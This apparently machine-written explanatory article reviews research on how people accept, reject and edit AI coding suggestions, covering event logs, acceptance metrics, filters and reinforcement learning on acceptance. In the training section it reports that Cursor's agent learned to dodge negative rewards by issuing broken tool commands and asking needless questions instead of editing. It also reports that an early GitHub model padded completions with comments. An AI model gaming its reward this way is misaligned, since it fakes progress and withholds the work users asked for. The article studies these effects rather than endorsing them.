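# How people accept, reject and edit AI suggestions during a task

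## Suggestions, responses and the logs that record them

An AI suggestion is any output that a machine-learning system offers for a person to take, change or refuse, such as the next line of a program, a phrase for a letter, a diagnosis or a command to run on the person's computer. Programmers, writers, translators, doctors and customer-support staff now receive such suggestions while they work. Software can keep a time-stamped record, called an event log, of when a suggestion appeared and which key the person pressed next. Researchers use event logs, together with video, eye tracking and interviews, to study how people accept, reject and edit suggestions.

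People respond to suggestions in the same loop in every setting. The system offers a suggestion, which the person may miss, for example if they are typing fast. If they notice it, they judge it, which can take a glance or ten minutes of testing, and then accept, reject or ignore it. After accepting it, they may still edit the text, delete it, or only then begin to check it, a habit known as deferred checking. Whatever they do changes the document or the conversation, and the system bases its next suggestion on the changed version.

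### Four forms of suggestion

Inline completion is the fastest form of suggestion and response. When a programmer pauses, the tool shows a possible continuation at the cursor in grey "ghost text". Pressing one key, usually Tab, adds the text to the file, and typing something different makes it disappear. GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, works this way. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar in-house tool at a large technology company.

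Chat interfaces have no key for accepting an answer, so anyone who studies a transcript has to infer whether the user accepted it from the user's next message, if there is one. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) sort replies into three classes. A user who asks "What is your source?" is checking, one who says the answer is wrong or supplies a different one is challenging, and one who carries on without doing either is accepting. Carrying on is weak evidence that the user believed the answer, because the transcripts don't record clicks on sources or visits to other websites. A user who verified the answer elsewhere before moving on looks the same as one who believed it at once.

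When a system advises on a decision, the person already has a question to answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and the system recommends an answer. Researchers call this a judge-advisor system, with the human as judge, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how experiments measure people's use of AI advice. Some experiments show the advice from the start. Others require an initial answer before showing the advice, then ask for a final one. Asking for an initial answer takes longer, but it lets researchers distinguish a doctor who would have said "tumour" anyway from one whom the advice persuaded.

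An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions, such as editing files and running commands, toward a goal. Its suggestions are proposed actions. In a permission prompt, the agent asks a person to approve or refuse one action, such as deleting a folder, before taking it. People can also let an agent proceed without asking. They then respond after it has started acting, by interrupting it or by sending a message that corrects it, rejects its work or reports that something is broken. Such messages are called pushback.

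### What a log holds

Copilot's log, as it stood in August 2022, is a good example because it is so simple. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), a study in which programmers labelled their own sessions, represents each entry as four values, (*t*, *A*, *P*, *S*). *t* is the time since the session began. *A* is the action: shown, accepted, rejected or browsed, where browsing means flicking through up to three alternatives. *P* is features of the prompt, the portion of existing code that Copilot sent to the language model, and *S* is features of the suggestion it returned. The following invented excerpt uses length as the only feature.

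| Time | Action | Prompt | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | shown | 310 characters | 1 line, 42 characters |
| 1.8 s | accepted | 310 characters | 1 line, 42 characters |
| 14.6 s | shown | 395 characters | 3 lines, 120 characters |
| 15.1 s | rejected | 395 characters | 3 lines, 120 characters |

The log has no entries between 1.8 and 14.6 seconds, when the programmer may have been rereading the accepted line, planning the next one or talking to a colleague. Mozannar and colleagues distinguish two types of gap, one from a suggestion's appearance to the person's action and the other from an action to the next suggestion. The first, called dwell time, is easy to compute (1.8 seconds for the line above), but the person may not have been looking at the suggestion the whole time.

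The rejection at 15.1 seconds is just as hard to interpret. Copilot logs a rejection when the programmer presses Escape, and also when she types something that differs from the suggestion. Half a second after the grey text appeared, she may have glanced at it and disliked it, or she may never have seen it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) therefore counts explicit cancellations separately. Pressing Escape, clicking the mouse or moving the cursor counts as one, but continuing to type does not. Even when a rejection is deliberate, the suggestion may have been poor or the programmer may not have wanted one at that moment, a distinction made in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024). A rejected suggestion can still have helped, for instance by reminding the programmer of a function's name while getting its arguments wrong.

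Acceptances can also be ambiguous. For *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built Clover, a code completion tool for students. Its log distinguishes cases that a count of Tab presses would combine. After pressing Tab, students may leave the code unchanged, edit it immediately or delete it. They may also type out the suggestion without pressing Tab, which the researchers call a "slow accept". A tool that recognises only the Tab key records a slow accept as text the student wrote unaided.

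Some logs are much more detailed than Copilot's. The log Jiang and colleagues obtained contains the code before the cursor, the full text of the suggestion, the time the model took to produce it, the fraction of it the developer accepted, the code the developer wrote by hand between suggestions, and any changes to accepted code before the next suggestion appeared. All of this still describes text and keystrokes. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) compares three existing record formats, designed for monitoring AI services, tracing agents' steps and recording how people program, and finds that none has a field for the user's own assessment of a response.

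### What each instrument records and leaves out

Researchers fill the gaps with other instruments, each of which has gaps of its own.

| Instrument | Records | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Editor telemetry | Suggestions shown, the response to each, times | Reading, reasons, work outside the editor |
| Keystroke log | Every character typed or deleted, cursor movements | What the writer read or thought during a pause |
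| Screen recording | Whatever was on the display, in order | Which part of the display the person attended to |
| Eye tracking | Where the eyes rested and for how long | Whether the person understood or agreed |
| Labels by participants afterwards | The person's own account of each stretch | What they forget, and brief activities within a stretch |
| Agent transcript linked to committed code | Requests, agent actions, interruptions, lines kept | Reading time, and sessions whose output the user threw away |

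Telemetry, the automatic reporting of events from inside an editor, runs in the background of ordinary work, so it can cover thousands of people for months. However, researchers must often use what it records as a proxy for what they want to measure. *Evolving with AI* (2026), which calls such data complex and noisy, uses the number of typed characters as a proxy for productivity and pastes from outside the editor as a proxy for code reuse. The log records the same event whether the pasted text is a chatbot's answer or a paragraph from a manual.

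A keystroke log records timestamped keyboard and cursor operations character by character. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) analyses such logs from people revising scientific abstracts. Researchers can use these logs to follow a text through its revisions, which makes them better suited to studying editing than a record of acceptances alone. However, they don't include the AI's suggestions unless the logger also stores the AI's output.

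Screen recordings show the documentation open in a browser tab and the test that failed, but somebody has to watch them, and Hutchison and colleagues call such methods labour-intensive and difficult to scale. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) add eye tracking because they worry that people interpreting video may see what they expect to see, and that participants explaining themselves in interviews may misremember. Their tracker sampled the eyes 60 times a second. To get good gaze data, they calibrated it before every task, kept the doors and windows closed with the same ceiling light on, and told participants to avoid large head movements. Analysts then divide the samples into fixations, when the eye holds still for more than about 200 milliseconds, and the quick jumps between them. In *GAZEAIDE*, Albarazi,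 Zakharov and colleagues (2026) present a newer prototype that estimates gaze from an ordinary webcam and stores it with the text on the screen, both in the editor and in conversations with an assistant.

Even a perfect gaze record wouldn't show what a person was thinking, so some studies ask the participants. Mozannar and colleagues had programmers watch a video of their own session and choose a label, such as "verifying suggestion", for each stretch between log entries. They kept the coding tasks to about 20 minutes and started the labelling straight afterwards, because people quickly forget what they were thinking. Each stretch gets only one label, so if a programmer examined a suggestion and then began to type, the stretch is labelled as typing and the examination is not recorded. People may also apply the same label differently. For coding agents, *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) combines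 the prompts, the screen recording, the test results and an explanation after the task, on the grounds that no single source shows what a developer can explain about the process or the resulting code.

An agent's transcript can be matched to the finished product. Programmers save their work in commits, which are recorded versions of a project. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) use these commits in *SWE-chat*, a collection of coding-agent sessions from public projects. They replay the agent's file edits in order, tag each line as the agent's or as older code, and look for the tagged lines in the commit. This method can overestimate how much of the agents' work users keep, because a user who abandons everything the agent wrote makes no commit, so the session never enters the collection. It can also underestimate it, because a user who rewrites the agent's idea in another file appears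 to have deleted it.

### Acceptance rate and retained share

Studies of these records often use two measures. The acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown. The retained share is the part of accepted or AI-written material still present after a stated time or at a stated point, such as a commit. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), a study of Copilot by its makers at GitHub, places both measures in a sequence of events. The editor detects opportunities for a completion, Copilot shows completions at some of them, and the programmer accepts some of those. The software then checks after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds whether the accepted text remains.

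Suppose a tool shows ten suggestions and a programmer accepts four, each 50 characters long. Later she deletes one of the four and changes 25 characters of another. Her acceptance rate is 4/10, or 40%. Of the 200 characters she accepted, 75 (50 + 25) were deleted or changed, so the retained share is 125/200, or 62.5%.

Small changes in definition can change these figures a good deal. Ziegler and colleagues count whole completions, whereas the example counts characters. Two of her four completions are untouched, so her persistence rate by their measure is 50%. Their looser version also counts a completion as persisting if it has changed by less than a third, measured by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. A change of 25 characters in 50 is above that limit, so her rate is still 50%.

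The acceptance rate also depends on how it is counted. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) proposes a "strong acceptance rate", which counts a suggestion only if the user edited less than half of it. The programmer's rate under that rule is 2/10, or 20%. Clover would also give 20% if she made her changes at once, because it treats an immediate edit after Tab as a form of rejection. The denominator varies too. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) leaves out suggestions that were on the screen for less than 750 milliseconds, to make sure that developers had a chance to see and understand the rest. If three of her six unaccepted suggestions had been on the screen for less time than that, her rate would be 4/7, or 57%. The published rates of two tools may therefore differ because they were counted differently.

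Agents complicate measures of code survival because they rewrite their own work. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, overwrites 20 of them and leaves 80, and 60 of those reach the commit. Baumann and colleagues would report that 60% of all the lines the agent wrote survived, and 75% of the lines it left for the user.

### Trust and reliance

None of these rates measures trust. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the system will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, discusses a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Reliance is acting on the system's output, a behaviour that logs can show. Trust and reliance often occur together, but Raees and Papangelis point out that people may have to rely on a system they have little trust in.

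To judge whether people relied on suggestions wisely, researchers also need to know whether the suggestions were right. Over-reliance is accepting wrong suggestions, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. Researchers cannot detect either from the acceptance rate alone. If five of ten suggestions are right, a person who accepts only those five has the same 50% acceptance rate as a person who accepts only the five wrong ones. Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than both the person alone and the AI alone, so an experiment that tests for it has to measure all three.

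## What predicts whether a suggestion is accepted

Programmers reject most of the code completions they are shown. A tool that could predict these rejections would spare them from reading unwanted suggestions and save its owner the cost of generating them. Several companies and university groups have therefore trained models on event logs to predict how a programmer will respond. The data these models need to predict accurately give some idea of what acceptance depends on.

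### The developer's record and the suggestion itself

Jiang and colleagues obtained six months of logs from 113 developers on 12 projects. They report 66,329 suggestions in the abstract but 66,239 in the method section, and the second figure matches the total of their training and test sets. They calculated 54 features for each suggestion. Some summarise the developer's previous seven days, such as the share of suggestions accepted, and others summarise the same period for the project. The rest describe the suggestion and its context, including its length and its similarity to the code before the cursor.

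With so many suggestions, even trivial differences between accepted and rejected ones would be statistically significant, so the researchers also required a minimum effect size. Roughly, if you paired accepted and rejected suggestions at random, the same kind had to have the higher value for a feature in at least 57% of pairs. Sixteen features passed. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted more suggestions, and a larger share of them, in the past week, and to projects with a similar history. Those developers also went longer between suggestions, and those projects had less code before the cursor. Jiang and colleagues think that frequent suggestions break people's concentration, and that having little preceding code may mean the file is new, when developers are more open to help.

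The editor's version number was the only feature of the moment that passed the test, and accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions. The company kept its model versions confidential but confirmed that newer editors generally used newer models. It attributes the decline in acceptance to libraries changing while the model's training data gets older, which makes suggestions fit current code less well.

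Jiang and colleagues found that developers who usually received longer suggestions that took longer to generate, measured by weekly averages for a developer or a project, accepted more of them. The length and generation time of an individual suggestion made no significant difference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that developers value quality over speed, but the averages don't show that a given developer prefers the longer of two suggestions.

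The researchers then trained a small neural network on 12 of the features and tested it on the most recent fifth of the log, where its accuracy was 0.973. Interpreting that figure requires the acceptance rate in the test set, which they don't state but which can be calculated from their other results. A general-purpose language model they tested for comparison correctly classified 3.8% of the accepted suggestions, 95.1% of the rejected ones and 86.4% overall. The overall figure is the average of the other two, weighted by how common accepted and rejected suggestions are. If *b* is the acceptance rate, then 0.038*b* + 0.951(1 − *b*) = 0.864, and *b* is about 9.5%. Always predicting "reject" would therefore give an accuracy of about 0.905.

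The network is still much better than the constant guess, since it cuts the errors from 9.5% of suggestions to 2.7%. The language model, which scored 0.864, and the company's existing filter, which scored 0.574, both did worse than the constant guess, so the improvements of 12.6% and 69.5% that Jiang and colleagues report are over very weak baselines. Their second test is more informative. It contains equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, so the constant guess scores 0.5, and the network scored 0.922. Used as a filter, the network would have hidden about 90% of the suggestions in the first test, including one in seven of those that developers accepted.

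The network predicts acceptance from the developer and the circumstances, and none of its 12 features describes the suggestion. For a given developer at a given moment, it would assign the same probability to a correct line and to a line of nonsense. However, a developer's past acceptance reflects not only habit but also the average quality of the suggestions they receive. Someone who writes very common kinds of code, for example, may accept more because the tool is better at writing it.

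The network's dependence on the editor version is a reason for caution. Without that feature, its accuracy falls to 0.899, slightly below the constant guess. The version can indicate when a suggestion was made, and perhaps which team received it if teammates update together, so the network may be relying on circumstances specific to this company. Testing on later suggestions from the same 12 projects can't rule that out.

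Acceptance is easier to predict when a model has information about the suggestion itself. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used two weeks of Copilot logs from 535 Microsoft programmers writing Python. The features included the suggestion's length, Copilot's confidence in it and a numerical representation of its text, along with the prompt and the programmer's recent actions. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen accepted suggestion above a randomly chosen rejected one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. The AUC was 0.795 with all the features and 0.631 without those describing the suggestion. Knowing the individual mattered much less, as the AUC was still 0.780 for programmers who were not in the training data.

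The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Jiang and colleagues described each suggestion only by its length and a similarity score, which are very weak indicators of whether it is right. The Microsoft evidence suggests that the content of a suggestion matters a lot, and a model without that information has to rely on the person's record. Neither kind of data includes what the programmer was doing at the time. When Mozannar and colleagues added that to a model in their earlier labelling study, its accuracy rose from 61.9% to 83.6%.

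### Timing

A code editor can't detect whether a programmer wants to be interrupted, but some events are likely to mark a pause in the work. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested three such events with an assistant that offered code quality improvements unprompted. Fifteen professional developers used it in a JetBrains editor for five days of ordinary work in May and June 2025. The assistant made 229 offers, which developers could open in the chat panel, dismiss or ignore.

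When the assistant offered to review changes after a commit, developers opened 52% of 155 offers. After they gave the AI an unclear instruction, they opened 46% of 35 offers and dismissed 23%. Just after they declined an edit by the AI, they opened 31% of 39 offers and dismissed 62%. Kuo and colleagues conclude that people welcome suggestions between pieces of work and resent them in the middle of a task.

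The middle-of-task figure of 62% comes entirely from people who had just said no to the AI. A second offer may have annoyed them whatever the timing, and one participant compared these offers to advertisements. The offers after unclear instructions also came in the middle of a task, and developers opened them nearly as often as those after commits. The gap was six percentage points, which could easily be chance with only 35 cases. The offers also differed in content, since some proposed a review of finished code and others proposed another attempt at a failed edit. So the study is decent evidence against following a refusal with another offer, and weaker evidence for a general rule about task boundaries.

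Developers who open a suggestion do not necessarily use it. In the survey at the end, 47% of participants said they felt comfortable accepting the suggestions, and 27% rated them reliable. Developers who accepted a snippet took 45.4 seconds on average to do so when the assistant had started the conversation, and 101.4 seconds when they had started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that the assistant's offers better fit what the developer was thinking about. Another possible explanation is that people ask for help with harder problems than the ones an assistant finds by itself.

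In interviews before the field study, seven JetBrains developers tried a prototype and often rejected suggestions because they were moving to another task, not because they disapproved of the content. A model that counts every logged rejection as disapproval will get these cases wrong.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

A suggestion takes up the programmer's time even if she rejects it, because she has to read it first. Mozannar and colleagues therefore propose that the tool show a suggestion only if doing so reduces the total time she can expect to spend on the code.

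Let *p* be the probability that she accepts, *V* the time she takes to read and judge the suggestion, *L* the time she waits for it, *E* the time she spends editing it if she accepts, and *W* the time she would need to write the code herself. Without a suggestion, the code takes *W*. With one, it takes *L* + *V* for certain, then *E* with probability *p* or *W* with probability 1 − *p*. (This assumes that writing the code takes as long after a rejection as it would have anyway.) Subtracting the second total from the first gives an expected saving of *p*(*W* − *E*) − *V* − *L*. The saving is positive when

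*p* > (*V* + *L*) / (*W* − *E*).

Suppose a line takes 24 seconds to write, 3 seconds to read and 4 seconds to correct after accepting, and the programmer waits 1 second for it. Reading and waiting take 4 seconds, and accepting saves 20 seconds of writing after corrections, so the tool should show the line if the chance of acceptance is above 4/20, or 20%. If the line calls an unfamiliar function and takes 11 seconds to judge, the threshold rises to 12/20, or 60%. A suggestion that is hard to check must therefore be much more likely to be accepted to be worth showing. The waiting time counts only if the programmer stops typing while the model runs.

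The rule is reliable only if the estimate of *E* is accurate. If a programmer accepts a wrong line and spends an hour on the resulting bug the following week, *E* should include that hour, but no log links it to the acceptance. The rule also doesn't count the value of a rejected suggestion that gave the programmer a useful idea.

In practice, even the simpler times are hard to predict. Mozannar and colleagues' best model of reading time explained only 13% of its variance, so they estimated *p* alone and compared it with a fixed cut-off. This approximates the rule but ignores how long each suggestion takes to judge. Their method uses two steps to avoid generating suggestions only to hide them. The first model predicts acceptance from just the code and the recent history, and the tool acts on that prediction if it is fairly certain either way. For example, someone who has rejected the last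 30 suggestions will probably reject the next one too. If the prediction is uncertain, the tool generates the suggestion and uses a fuller model to decide whether to display it.

The researchers tested the method on old logs that recorded whether programmers had accepted each suggestion. A cautious setting would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, 94.7% of which programmers had rejected. About half of the hidden suggestions would not have needed to be generated at all. A more aggressive setting, which always generated the suggestion before deciding whether to hide it, would have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%.

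Mozannar and colleagues estimate that the aggressive setting would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%. As they expect, this is an overestimate, partly because their formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances. Out of 1,000 suggestions, programmers accepted 225. The filter would have hidden 529 of the 1,000, including 46 that programmers accepted (8.7% of 529). That leaves 179 acceptances among 471 visible suggestions, a rate of 38%. Programmers would have read about half as many suggestions and lost a fifth of the ones they accepted.

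### A filter that used only editor behaviour

Hiding suggestions can't by itself create new acceptances, which limits how much a filter can raise the acceptance rate. If people accept a share *a* of suggestions and the filter hides a share *s*, the new rate is at most *a*/(1 − *s*), reached only if people would have rejected every hidden suggestion.

*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter added to a coding assistant in live use at ITMO University in Saint Petersburg. Before the language model runs, the filter predicts whether the developer will accept a suggestion, using inputs such as typing speed, pauses, undo commands, the number of error messages and the share of recent suggestions accepted. It never examines the instruction or the suggestion, and the only input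 derived from the code is a complexity score. If the predicted chance of acceptance is 10% or less, the assistant makes no suggestion.

The share of recent suggestions a person had accepted was the most influential input. In Jiang and colleagues' network, a similar measure ranked second, after the editor version. People were less likely to accept a suggestion when they were typing fast without pauses, or when they were often using the editor's help functions and automatic fixes. Al Awad and colleagues suggest that the fast typing is a sign of concentration, that the use of help and fixes is a sign of a difficult problem, and that people are less receptive in both states.

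Before the filter, developers accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions, or 18.4%. Afterwards, the assistant received 2,190 requests and suppressed 768 of them (35%), and developers accepted 486 of the remaining 1,422, or 34.2%. At the old rate, 2,190 requests would have produced about 403 acceptances. Even a perfect filter could only have preserved those, but developers accepted 83 more. The ceiling on the acceptance rate is therefore 18.4/(1 − 0.35), or 28.3%, about six percentage points below the reported rate.

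The filter seems to have worked as expected. On 464 held-out suggestions from the earlier period, it screened out 41.6% of the rejected ones and 3.5% of the accepted ones. At those rates, it would suppress about 35% of requests, as it did in live use, and raise the acceptance rate to about 27%. Hiding unwanted suggestions therefore accounts for a bit more than half of the increase.

Al Awad and colleagues compared two periods and did not randomly assign people to work with or without the filter, so the increase in acceptance has several possible explanations. Only nine people used the assistant regularly, and most of them had never used an AI plugin in an editor, so they may have learned when its suggestions were worth taking. The tasks may also have changed. If the people who accept suggestions most often made a larger share of the requests in the second period, the overall rate would rise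 even if nobody changed their behaviour. The filter could also have done more than hide suggestions, since people who see fewer bad ones may look more carefully at the rest. A significance test found that the increase was very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test assumes the suggestions were independent, although they came from a handful of people's requests, and it can't distinguish between these explanations.

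Filters that depend on past acceptance have another problem, which a four-month trial may be too short to reveal. When a tool hides a suggestion, it can't record how the person would have responded. A developer who rejects several bad suggestions in a row then sees fewer, and has fewer chances to show that her needs have changed. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut for showing hidden suggestions, which would also help fill this gap in the data.

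### Training models on acceptance

Companies that make coding tools can also use people's responses to change the model that writes the suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor did this for its completion tool, Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor wanted the model itself to learn when not to make a suggestion, instead of relying on a separate filter like the one a programmer found inside Copilot in 2022. That filter computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language and the response to the previous suggestion, and withheld any suggestion that scored below 15%.

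The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that received higher rewards. In Jain's simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This is the threshold rule again, except that Cursor picks the cut-off directly instead of deriving it from reading and writing times. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

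The calculation is valid only for responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions and collecting responses to them, a cycle that takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model, from September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01).

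GitHub has published similar figures for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code as well as new lines. The figures come from experiments that compared each 2025 release with the version then in use. The last column below is the product of the other two.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
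| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Only the April release led people to accept more suggestions. The May release followed complaints that the tool made too many suggestions, and its higher acceptance rate is what would result from removing ones that nobody wanted. That would still be useful, and developers also hid suggestions 20% less often. But judged by acceptance rate alone, the May release would seem more than twice as big an improvement as the April one.

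Another weakness of acceptance as a target is that a model can raise it by suggesting less at a time. The first line of a ten-line function is more likely to be right than all ten lines, so a programmer is more likely to accept it. Mozannar and colleagues tested this with 164 programming problems whose correct solutions they already had. They cut each solution off at every possible point and used a predictor of acceptance to find the fragment most likely to be accepted. When the prompt contained only a description of the problem, no length was favored. When the prompt also contained at least one line of code, the predictor scored a fragment from the shortest fifth highest for over 60 of the problems, and for at least 40 the top fragment was just the first token, such as a single word. Part of this preference may come from the predictor's training examples, which all came from Copilot and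 may have included many short suggestions.

GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate with Copilot, but this can favour a large number of short, simple suggestions, according to its October 2025 article *The road to better completions*. The company now also measures accepted and retained characters, the amount of suggested text that people accept and then keep. Suppose one model offers 10 characters at a time, and people accept 60% of its suggestions and keep all of the accepted text. Another offers 100 characters at a time, and people accept 20% of its suggestions and keep four-fifths of the accepted text. The first model has three times the acceptance rate, but it contributes an average of 6 characters per suggestion, compared with 16 for the second. GitHub reports that its new model increased retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

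Counting retained characters favours long suggestions, including padded ones, and a programmer may leave a superfluous comment in place because deleting it isn't worth the trouble. GitHub uses retained characters in live experiments to decide which model to release, but doesn't describe them as the reward in training, where it uses scores for quality, relevance and helpfulness. Even so, an early version learned to write overlong completions full of comments, and the company had to add a penalty for them. For next edit suggestions, the reward comes from a large language model that grades each proposed edit, including how easy the change is to read on the screen. Such a grader can penalise a bad suggestion that a hurried programmer would have accepted. However, GitHub wrote the grader's standards, and they may differ from what programmers want. None of these targets measures time saved, and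 programmers who accept more suggestions don't necessarily save more time.

Cursor has since applied the same approach to Composer, its coding agent. In March 2026 Cursor reported that a version trained on users' responses made edits that stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The training also caused failures that a completion tool could not have. According to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, the model learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken commands to its tools and by asking unnecessary questions instead of editing.

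## How people check suggestions, before and after accepting them

A programmer who presses Tab to accept a Copilot suggestion may have read it closely, or may plan to read it once it is in the file. Copilot logs the same event in both cases, but Mozannar and colleagues could distinguish them using the labels programmers gave their own sessions.

### Twelve activities in a coding session

The 21 participants all worked at the same large company, and 11 of them had never used Copilot. Each spent an average of 12 minutes on one of eight short tasks, such as writing tests or plotting data, and nearly all used Python. The August 2022 version of Copilot showed them 1,024 suggestions, and they accepted 34%. They then divided their recordings into 3,137 labelled stretches, averaging about five seconds each, using one of 12 activities as the label for each stretch. The table gives each activity's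 share of the session and the probability that programmers accepted a suggestion on the screen during it.

| Activity | Share of time | Probability of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a suggestion | 22.4% | 0.80 |
| Writing new code | 14.1% | 0.07 |
| Editing the last suggestion | 11.9% | 0.03 |
| Writing a prompt | 11.6% | 0.11 |
| Testing and debugging | 11.3% | 0.23 |
| Thinking about new code to write | 10.9% | 0.12 |
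| Looking up documentation | 7.5% | 0.00 |
| Editing their own code | 4.3% | 0.07 |
| Waiting for a suggestion | 4.2% | 0.10 |
| Deferring a check | 1.4% | 0.98 |
| Writing documentation | 0.5% | 0.40 |
| Not thinking about the code | 0.01% | – |

Checking took 22.4% of the session, more than any other activity. Together with writing prompts, waiting for suggestions, editing them and deferring checks, it makes up the 51.5% of the session that Mozannar and colleagues attribute to Copilot. They didn't observe anyone doing the tasks without Copilot, so the 51.5% doesn't measure time lost to it. A programmer who writes every line herself also has to plan and reread. The 22.4% may understate checking, because running an accepted suggestion is one way to check it, but that time was labeled as testing and debugging, which took another 11.3%.

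The researchers also calculated how often each of the 12 activities followed each of the others. The most likely change was from writing new code to checking a suggestion, with a probability of 0.59. After writing a prompt, programmers checked a suggestion with a probability of 0.54 and waited for one with a probability of 0.25. If people moved between activities at random, each probability would be 1/12, or about 0.08. Overall, the next activity was about as hard to predict as a choice between five equally likely options (an entropy rate of 2.24 bits, compared with 3.58 for random movement among 12).

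Programmers accepted 80% of the suggestions they were checking and very few of those that appeared while they were doing something else. This doesn't show that checking makes people accept, because they probably stop to check the suggestions that look promising, and typing past the others usually counts as rejecting them. The labels may also exaggerate the difference. Participants labeled their own activity after seeing how each stretch ended, so they may have labeled a pause as checking because they then accepted the suggestion.

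A rejection can mean little when someone is still writing a prompt, which is usually a comment describing the code they want. Programmers accepted only 11% of the suggestions that appeared at this stage, but 81% of the 59 attempts to write a prompt eventually led to an accepted suggestion. One participant asked for the indices of the highest value in a table of correlations, and Copilot suggested code that returned the value itself. The participant read the code, rejected it, reworded the comment and accepted the next suggestion. Reading the rejected code was useful because it showed what was wrong with the request.

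Three of the probabilities are uncertain because Mozannar and colleagues give different figures in their running text than in their table. The text gives 0.70 for checking, 0.20 for thinking about new code and 0.16 for writing a prompt. The same discrepancy appears in the preprint and in the version published at the CHI conference in 2024. The table is more likely to be right, at least for prompts, because a separate count in the paper found that programmers accepted 10.7% of 234 suggestions shown while they were writing a prompt. The three activities are in nearly the same order in both sets of figures, with checking far ahead.

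Programmers can spend the same share of their time checking suggestions but accept very different proportions of them. In the supplement to their paper, Mozannar and colleagues report that programmers spent 30% of their time checking on each of two tasks, but accepted 24% of suggestions when adding features to an existing class and 55% when implementing logistic regression, a standard statistical method, from scratch. Only five programmers did these two tasks, so the rates are rough, but they fit the idea that Copilot writes a textbook method more easily than an addition to someone else's code.

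### Accepting first and checking later

Participants labelled 61 stretches as deferred checking. Mozannar and colleagues give two reasons for deferring. Editors colour the different parts of code once it is in the file, which makes it easier to read than the grey text of a suggestion. And when Copilot suggests code a line at a time, a line may make sense only after the next few have arrived. In one example, Copilot suggested a line that called a function named "cost", which did not exist yet. It later suggested that function, which called another unwritten function. To judge the original line, a programmer had to accept it and keep going.

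The suggestions that people deferred checking averaged 76 characters and those they checked first averaged 69, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected people to defer checking long suggestions.

Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted without checking first, and 18% of those they checked before accepting. Some difference is inevitable, because people who check first reject many of the bad suggestions they would otherwise have to edit, but a rough calculation suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Out of 100 suggestions that programmers check first, they accept 80 and edit 14 of those, leaving 66 accepted and unedited. Out of 100 that they defer checking, they accept 98 and edit 52, leaving 46. If the two groups of suggestions were equally good, these totals should be similar, so the deferred suggestions were probably worse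 or less complete to begin with. People may defer checking when they see a suggestion as a draft, in which case deferring would predict an edit without causing it.

Deferred checking also makes checking time look much shorter than it is. Deferred suggestions were accepted an average of 3.25 seconds after they appeared, and a log of acceptances records only that time. But in 53.2% of cases the programmer checked the suggestion immediately after accepting it, for an average of 22.5 seconds. Those later checks add an average of about 12 seconds per deferred suggestion (0.532 × 22.5), which brings the average checking time to about 15.2 seconds, in line with the 15.21 that Mozannar and colleagues report.

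Few programmers spent close to 15 seconds. Nearly half moved on after about 3 seconds, and the rest spent about 26 seconds in total. The median rose only from 2 seconds to 6.5. When programmers checked before accepting, they went back to check again 19% of the time, which raised their average time from 4 seconds to 7.

Deferred suggestions took about twice as long to check as the others, so deferring a check didn't save any checking time on average. This comparison could be off in either direction. If someone accepts four lines and then reads them together, the whole reading time may count towards the last line. But if she accepts a line, writes some code of her own and then returns to check the line, that later check isn't counted. The time from a suggestion's appearance to its acceptance is a poor estimate of how long it takes to judge, and this matters for the threshold rule that decides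 whether a suggestion is worth showing. Mozannar and colleagues also advise against treating acceptance as approval, and recommend counting the suggestions that survive for a period such as ten minutes.

### When a check is worth the effort

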